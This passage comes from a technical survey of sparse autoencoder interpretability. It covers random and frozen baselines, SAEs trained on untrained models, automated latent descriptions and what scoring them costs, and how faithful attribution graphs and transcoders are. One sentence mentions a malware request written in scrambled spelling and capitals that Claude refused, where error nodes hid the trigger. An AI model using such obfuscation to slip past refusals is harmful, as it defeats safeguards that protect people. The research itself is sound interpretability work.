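where v is any direction at right angles to u. Nearly every feature is almost at right angles to u, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore point v at the feature, which gives the latent a cosine of 0.6 with it, about 29 times what chance would give. Several latents can do better together. If five of them fire equally on the same feature, the 0.6 parts add up while the random parts mostly don't, and the sum has a cosine of 0.86 with the feature.

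Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Their fully frozen decoder, with starting directions drawn in the same way, completes the series:

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest turn | Cosine reachable with a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
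| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

They emphasise that probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that these scores cannot show that features are meaningful. But going from 1 to 0.95, which lets each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, brings more than half of the total gain in explained variance and most of the gain in editing, so even this baseline learns something about the activations.

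They chose the limit of 0.8 after tracking a JumpReLU SAE during training. A tenth of the way through training, the SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. They suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. But a cosine of 0.8 means a direction has turned by about 37 degrees, which isn't a small change in 2,304 dimensions.

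Part of their conclusion still holds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature is not an accurate copy of it, and would fail the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used to match latents. A good editing score therefore does not require individually accurate directions, and is not proof of them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

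### Scores for a fully random dictionary

Chanin also tested a random SAE whose only learned parameter is a threshold, set to match the L0 of the Gemma Scope SAE. The table compares the original SAE, the version with the shuffled decoder and the random SAE on six SAEBench scores.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, newer test suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
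| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Separating related classes | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Editing one attribute | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random SAE scored lower on all six, although the gap in class separation is uncertain because that score is noisy. This is direct evidence against the claim that SAEs learn nothing. However, the random baseline is also high. If guessing gives 0.5 on the first test, the random SAE achieves about two thirds of the original's above-chance accuracy. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any topic.

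The gap in editing scores is much clearer here than with the frozen baselines, probably because each frozen baseline still trains its other half. With a frozen encoder, for example, the decoder can learn what to output whenever a random latent fires. A high editing score therefore requires only that the encoder and decoder fit each other, not that both match the model's features.

A score can separate trained from random SAEs and still rank trained ones poorly. On artificial data, the score for removing a misleading association ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Both this score and the score for separating classes fell during training on Gemma 2 2B when the test removed 500 latents at once. Probing accuracy followed the true quality of the directions more closely, but it saturated. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even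 though the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

High probing accuracy does not require SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary read directly from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. It comes from the model's own weights, so it is not random, but the result shows that little of the probing score depends on SAE training.

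### SAEs trained on untrained models

The other kind of null test leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens and 32 active latents. They compared five versions of each model:

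- the ordinary trained model;
- one with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- one with random weights everywhere except in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector as its starting point.

For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote descriptions and then used them to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction quality was often similar for trained and randomised versions. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens produced the same pattern in the two models that Heap and colleagues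 checked.

Structure in the text can explain much of this. Suppose the starting vector for each token is x = D × z, where z is a sparse code for what the token is and D holds the directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

```
W × x = (W × D) × z
```

The code z stays the same and only the directions change. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "small" after many random layers, because "small" always enters the network as the same vector. The control removes this consistency, and its latents are no longer interpretable. Heap and colleagues also found signs that the outputs of random MLPs look sparser than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more.

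The paper's example latents fit this account. In randomised versions of the largest model, one latent at layer 12 fired on "small", and one at layer 24 fired on "tasks". These latents may well be faithful to the random network, which does carry information about those words. But the test shows that a good description of a latent is not evidence of something the model learned in training.

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. In the trained model, latents at later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, but in the randomised models they still fired on only one or a few. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

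The problem also appears outside text. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reports results for SAEs on a network that analyses sprays of particles from collisions. SAEs on an untrained copy left 0.6% to 3.7% of the variance unexplained, no more than SAEs on the trained network did. In another control, the team shuffled each of the 128 numbers in the activations independently across tokens, which destroys every relationship between them. Up to 32% of latents still recurred across random seeds, because each lined up with one of the 128 numbers. Agreement between seeds therefore also needs to be compared with a null baseline.

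### Measures that pass the null test

Some tests show a clear difference, mostly tests of specific knowledge that the model could only have learned from training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves, and checked whether the latents could reconstruct the board. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a randomly initialised copy. Simple classifiers trained on the activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured much, but not all, of the board information in the activations.

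The first layer holds little information about the board, but SAEs at that layer scored 0.52 on this test because many pieces are still on their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

The survey also reports that dictionaries with random frozen directions do worse at reproducing a specific change in the model's behaviour with only a few latent edits. This test is stricter than the editing test above, in which training chooses which latents to swap.

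*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs that EleutherAI trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. A measure of how unevenly an SAE's directions share the activation space was near its minimum for the random copy and higher for the trained model at all ten layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses artificial data to compare a TopK decoder with random directions as the starting point for another dictionary-learning method. With the decoder, the match with the true features began at 0.87 instead of 0.30 and reached 0.94 in 5 rounds instead of about 50.

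*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary on a practical task, using latents to match equivalent entries from different databases. On biomedical data, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity, on a scale where 1 means the right entry always ranks first. The random dictionary did worse than the original activations.

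These controls vary widely in how much computing and storage they need. A fully random SAE needs no training, and Chanin set its threshold with 20,000 tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so adding all three frozen baselines raises the total for one SAE from 12 GPU-hours to 48. The frozen baselines can reuse the stored activations, but an untrained model produces different ones. Storing 100 million of these in a 16-bit format takes another 0.8 TB per site for a model the size of Pythia-6.9B.

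## Whether verbal descriptions of latents are accurate

People usually find and use a latent through a short verbal description, which can be wrong even if the latent matches a real feature. *DECODE* (2026) points out that no latent comes with a correct description to compare against. Researchers instead test whether the description predicts when the latent fires.

### Writing and scoring a description

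Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a widely used procedure:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which it fires and list how strongly. Another language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads them and writes a description.
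3. Give the description and new excerpts to a scorer, also a language model, which predicts where the latent fires.

The scorer's task can take several forms. In detection, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description. In simulation, it predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

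One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the strongest examples, Llama described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A scorer using this description correctly classified 148 of 200 excerpts, a detection accuracy of 0.74. The latent fires in half of the excerpts. If the scorer correctly rejected all 100 where the latent doesn't fire, it recognised only 48 of the 100 where it does. Given examples from all levels of activation, Llama included "buff" and "Buffy" in its description, and accuracy rose to 0.93.

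The typical latent's description scored about 0.75 on both detection and fuzzing, where guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by people scored about the same as Llama's, so a better writer may not raise scores much.

The same description can score high on one test and low on another. One latent activates on "is" in certain sentences, and Llama described it as verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal writing. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence has such a verb. Another description, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a web address but not predict which parts of it activate the latent.

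A latent can score highly without being informative. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, a latent for infectious mononucleosis had an F1 score of 1.00, and a Gemma Scope latent for the word "often" scored almost as high, at 0.98.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

The "buffer" description was too narrow because it was based only on the strongest activations. Across more than 500 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written this way were good at ruling out excerpts where the latent was inactive but missed many weaker activations. Their median fuzzing accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for descriptions based on examples from all activation levels. Testing the descriptions only on the strongest activations would have hidden the problem.

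Varied examples can also obscure the pattern. When Llama was shown varied examples for a latent that responds to food, it wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and quantities, with a detection accuracy of 0.54. Its description based on the strongest examples, which mentioned food and leftovers, scored 0.89.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that descriptions with high simulation scores can still be inaccurate. They tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test texts that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the texts on which the neurons fired.

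The simulation test used five texts with strong activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it and reveals the mistake. These results are for neurons, which are often polysemantic, so they don't show how often descriptions of SAE latents fail. But a simulation test for latents is also likely to miss this kind of mistake if it uses the same mix of texts.

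*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of an SAE latent that Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

Vague wording makes such errors harder to spot. Huang and colleagues note that over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to" and ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-text descriptions with ones written in a structured language. These were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, and more concise and consistent.

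### Texts that fit but leave the latent silent

If a text fits the description but doesn't activate the latent, either the description is too broad or the latent is unreliable. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the description. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the share that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. In early trials, adding an automated description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too broad.

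In this test on a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore came from the latents and not from poor imitations.

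Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Absorption is one likely cause, since a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one does. The test excluded 79% of latents at the larger width because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened. Rare latents, the main reason for building such a wide dictionary, therefore remain largely untested.

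### What a latent does to the output

A description of what triggers a latent may reveal little about its effect. Huang and colleagues tested this for neurons by copying their values from one prompt to another. If a neuron represents the year, putting its value from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random groups did.

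Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also tested SAE latents in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One latent activates on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Describing only the input text or only the effect on output would be incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

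To test whether descriptions match a latent's effects, researchers amplified the latent while the model generated text. They then gave a language model the latent's description and three sets of texts, two of which were written with other latents amplified, and had it choose the set that matched. With ordinary descriptions of residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

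Descriptions based on the output words that a latent's direction promotes raised this to 56.5%. Finding those words takes a single matrix multiplication, but the method works poorly for latents that words don't naturally capture, such as those that track position. Ordinary descriptions were better at predicting what activates a latent, and combining the two kinds generally gave the best results on both tests.

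Output words can also help find inputs that activate latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on residual-stream latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and activated 62% of them. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so these latents may still never fire on ordinary text.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions predicted when latents fired and how well separate descriptions, based on the latents' effects, predicted the model's output. One latent that promotes words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6, because the contexts that activate it are hard to summarise. A low score can therefore mean that researchers described when a latent fires but should have described its effect on the output.

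### How far to trust the scores

Some scoring data contains clues to the correct answer that are unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. Excerpts where the latent did not fire had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, and those where it fired had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the excerpts where the latent did not fire, was 96.9% accurate, while the language models that read the descriptions were 83.8% accurate. A version that used only the marks was 90.2% accurate on 500 other latents.

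The language models do not seem to have relied on this clue. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. On excerpts cut at random positions, one commercial scorer's simulations correlated with the true values at 0.33 with the right descriptions and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between latents. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a score is hard to interpret without such a control.

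Scores also depend on details of the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

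Average scores changed much less than the scores of individual latents. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but most of the ten best latents in one random sample were not among the ten best in another. Some of these changes in ranking would happen even in a precise test if many latents were about equally good.

Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable measure and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, however, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). These findings can both hold, because a measure that agrees with people on average may still be too noisy for choosing individual latents.

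Google DeepMind used a form of detection to test Gemma Scope 2 latents from residual-stream SAEs at four layers of Gemma 3 1B. Latents that fire more often scored slightly lower. They may respond to more varied contexts, which are harder to summarise. The test may also be easier for rare latents, because random excerpts seldom resemble the ones on which a rare latent fires, and even a rough description can then distinguish the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest using excerpts that activate similar latents as harder counterexamples. Without a comparison dictionary, a high score is also weak evidence of what SAE training achieved, since partly random dictionaries can score nearly as well.

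### What it costs to describe a dictionary

Describing a latent takes one call to a language model. Scoring the description on 100 excerpts takes another 20 calls, because each call covers five excerpts. A dictionary of a million latents therefore needs a million calls to write the descriptions and 20 million to score them. Paulo and colleagues published prices per 100,000 latents, and the table shows those prices scaled up to a million latents.

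| Scoring method | Input tokens per latent | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

They estimate that writing a million descriptions costs only $200. This looks low, because reading the 40 excerpts for each latent would alone cost over $400 at the table's price per token for Llama. Still, writing descriptions is far cheaper than scoring them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 latents cost about $5 and scoring the descriptions cost about $45. At that rate, describing and scoring a million latents would cost about $93,000.

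These prices don't include the search for examples. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. Finding 40 examples for a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens takes about 4 billion tokens. Running Gemma 2 9B on that much text takes 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than it took to train an SAE of this width for Gemma Scope.

Detection scoring costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, but it does not test whether a description identifies the right token. Using a smaller model as the scorer is also cheaper, but the smaller model makes more mistakes itself. Median fuzzing accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.70 when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model.

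The cheapest way to score descriptions, at about $500 for a million latents, is to convert descriptions and excerpts into vectors and compare them. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings. It fails when a description is accurate but doesn't resemble the text. For a latent that fires on "plus", a description about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 with this method, where guessing gives 0.5.

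Scoring each description on fewer excerpts lowers the cost proportionally but makes the score noisier. If a description's true accuracy is 0.75, the standard error of its score is about 0.04 with 100 excerpts and 0.14 with ten. This noise has little effect on a dictionary's average score, which a team could estimate by running detection on 1,000 latents for about $6. It matters much more when a team has to choose particular latents, but for a monitor that uses only 150, even token-by-token simulation with Claude would cost about $330.

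## Whether sparse circuits follow the model's own computation

An accurate description of a latent does not explain how the model got from a prompt to its answer. To study that, researchers join latents into circuits, which are graphs whose edges show how strongly one latent affects another. But a circuit can produce the right output through steps that the model does not take, in which case it lacks mechanistic faithfulness.

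### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues built what they call sparse feature circuits from ordinary SAE latents. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the method, they start with a number that measures a behaviour, such as how strongly a model prefers "is" to "are" after a singular subject. They use a linear approximation to estimate how much every latent contributes to that number at once, because changing the latents one at a time would take a separate run for each. They then keep the latents with the largest effects. They also add each SAE's reconstruction error to the graph as an error node, so the calculation still includes whatever the SAE missed.

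Researchers tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 latents preserved most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. However, the circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and preserved only 21% of the behaviour. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream also severely disrupted the model, so the circuits depended on parts that nobody had explained.

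Circuits are hard to trace through SAE latents because MLPs lie between them. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an SAE latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one latent on another depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, and the connection between two latents becomes a multiplication once the attention patterns are fixed.

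### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a "replacement model" by replacing the output of every MLP in a language model with the reconstructions of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents can write to several layers.

The replacement model's errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a more exact version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. It reuses the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer. It also adds back the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction. Every activation then equals the original model's on that prompt.

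With these quantities fixed, a latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

```
edge from s to t  =  value of s × weight from s to t
input to t        =  sum of all edges into t
```

The weight measures how much the directions s writes overlap with the encoder weights of t, including anything attention carries between tokens. If s has the value 2 and the weight is 0.6, s contributes 1.2 to the input of t. If another latent contributes −0.3 and an error node 0.4, the total input is 1.3, and t fires if its threshold is below that. An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt, from the tokens through the latents to the predicted word. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

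The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and then group latents with similar roles by hand. Computing the graph takes a backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs they want to trace, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential latents because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

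### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a CLT of 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The graph has these main steps:

1. Latents for "Dallas" activate latents for Texas.
2. Latents for "capital" activate latents that make the model more likely to name a capital.
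3. Both groups activate latents that promote the word "Austin".
4. Those latents raise the score of "Austin" as the next word.

There is also a shortcut that reaches "Austin" without the intermediate steps.

These findings describe the local replacement model, so the team tested them by changing latents in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas latents but hardly changed the latents for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", Claude answered "Sacramento".

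The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". It does not confirm the rest of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

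Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude correctly chose B, but the graph led back only to latents that fire just after "(b)" and did not explain how Claude had picked out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

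Error nodes can also hide the computation. One request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered Claude's refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, although it can matter that a latent is inactive. For example, Claude has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about a familiar name, a researcher has to know what kept the "unable to answer" latents inactive.

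These gaps are at least visible or predictable. A greater danger is a graph with few gaps that shows the wrong steps.

### How a stand-in can use a different method

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A bad choice of SAE latents can make the model's computation hard to follow, but SAE latents don't describe how that computation works. Transcoder latents replace the MLP's own steps, so they are an account of how the MLP computes its output. A transcoder could match the MLP on all its training data by a different method and then give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

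A substitute model can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a graph explains the substitute first, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Olah notes that each transcoder has to predict the correct output of one layer with a single nonlinear step, so it has less freedom to diverge from the original than a network that only has to match the final answer. His toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism.

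The task is to turn a list of numbers into their absolute values. The true mechanism has two neurons for each number:

```
yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)
```

If a number is −0.7, for example, the second neuron outputs 0.7 and the first outputs zero. Most numbers in the training data are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the two neurons for each number almost exactly.

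Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. This input, p, has 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The true mechanism treats it like any other input, but the transcoder learned an additional latent for it:

```
contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ × (p · x) − b)
```

With λ = 1 and b = 2, this latent equals 1 on p and writes the correct answer, (1, 1, 1, 0, …), by itself. The latents for the first three numbers also change and no longer fire on p.

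The memorised solution and the true mechanism both reconstruct p perfectly, but sparsity favours the memorised solution because it uses one active latent for p instead of three. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determines whether a memorising latent forms.

As a simplified example with round numbers, suppose the latent for the first number becomes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the latents for the second and third change in the same way. All three output zero on p, and each is still correct when its own number is positive and the others are zero. But for the input (1, 1, 0), the transcoder gives (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). If the first three numbers rarely occur together except in p, this error adds little to the training loss.

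The wrong mechanism is detectable even on p, where the output is right. Raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 should raise only the first output, but the memorised latent raises all three. The Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input, records this difference. Here is the part for the first three numbers:

```
true mechanism      transcoder
   1  0  0            1  1  1
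   0  1  0            1  1  1
   0  0  1            1  1  1
```

Olah proposes penalising the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing both in full would take an enormous amount of computation, so the method compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent, though the latents for the three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

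Matching the model's Jacobian has weaknesses as a remedy. A transcoder can match it using latents that have large weights but barely fire. An exact match may also be undesirable, because the Jacobian of a model that stores features in superposition includes interference that a clean account should leave out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and with low confidence.

### Jacobians in real transcoders

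*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures the alignment between two Jacobians in a language model, which is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and the MLP had an alignment of about 0.3.

Almost all of this came from latents that closely resemble a single neuron in both encoder weights and direction. Those latents alone also scored about 0.3, while the others scored about 0.05. In 13 published transcoders, the neuron-like latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for around half of all latent activity in late layers, and more in some models.

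Keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons gave an alignment about as high as the transcoder's 0.3, or higher, even though those neurons are part of the model's mechanism. Much of the distance from 1 may therefore come from sparsity. The 0.05 is a more serious problem, because it means that most of the dictionary carries almost no information about how the MLP responds to small changes. Some of those latents may still correspond to larger changes, which a Jacobian does not measure.

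An experiment on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like latents at one layer reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents at that layer had strong effects on the answers.

Results from a model with known features are more favourable to transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's. Training the transcoder to reproduce a computation apparently ruled out some convenient but wrong dictionaries. Still, 0.709 is far from an exact match, and correct directions do not guarantee that the latents activate for the right reasons.

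### Testing the replacement model

The simplest test is to run the replacement model without corrections and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million latents, matched the original's prediction on 50% of prompts. Its reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5% per layer, but errors can accumulate because each layer works on the imperfect outputs of earlier layers. The test also used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

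The choice of prompts can change this figure greatly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of a 0.6-billion-parameter network, on prompts from the task under study. Neither figure shows whether the replacement model reached the token by the same steps.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from latents and 20% from errors, and those latents get 70% of their input from the prompt's tokens and 30% from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes, here 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight for influential nodes, so a node that gets some of its input from errors still counts in part. In this example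 it is about 0.76.

In Draye and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Pruning lowers completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out a good deal. Both scores are also calculated inside the stand-in, so the memorised latent in Olah's toy model would score perfectly on p.

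### Comparing interventions in the two models

Interventions are a more direct test of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each latent in them, one latent at a time, and measured how much later latents changed in the original model. The graphs predicted the relative sizes of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The comparison did not take into account whether an effect was positive or negative.

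In experiments of this kind, some agreement between the graph and the results is automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. An edge that ends at or before that layer has to behave as the graph predicts. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will weaken B almost by construction. Testing whether C and the model's answer also change is more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output as their most important evidence.

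Most of the case studies are also coarse tests. The researchers change whole groups of latents, often push them to negative values instead of zero, and choose the layer where the effect is largest. Success shows that a group pushes the output in the expected direction, but gives little evidence of how strong particular edges are. The grouping can also mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported that latents with similar strongest examples and output words often have different effects on behaviour. Several latents that fire on "green" are an example.

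In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

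More training did not solve this. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better and had higher graph scores, but their responses to changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful. A team that chooses its CLT by reconstruction error could therefore use more compute without explaining the mechanism more accurately.

### Whether a smaller graph is a truer one

A CLT costs more to train and store than separate transcoders for each layer, and its main attraction is simpler graphs. These figures come from individual prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used as examples, with 10 million latents of each kind:

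| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind also found that CLTs gave smaller graphs, and it illustrates the comparison with one prompt about an acronym. Adding a skip connection made the graphs smaller still for both kinds of transcoder. A skip connection is a matrix that maps an MLP's input directly to its output and handles the linear part of the computation. It improves reconstruction, but the graphs are smaller partly because whatever passes through the matrix no longer appears as a node.

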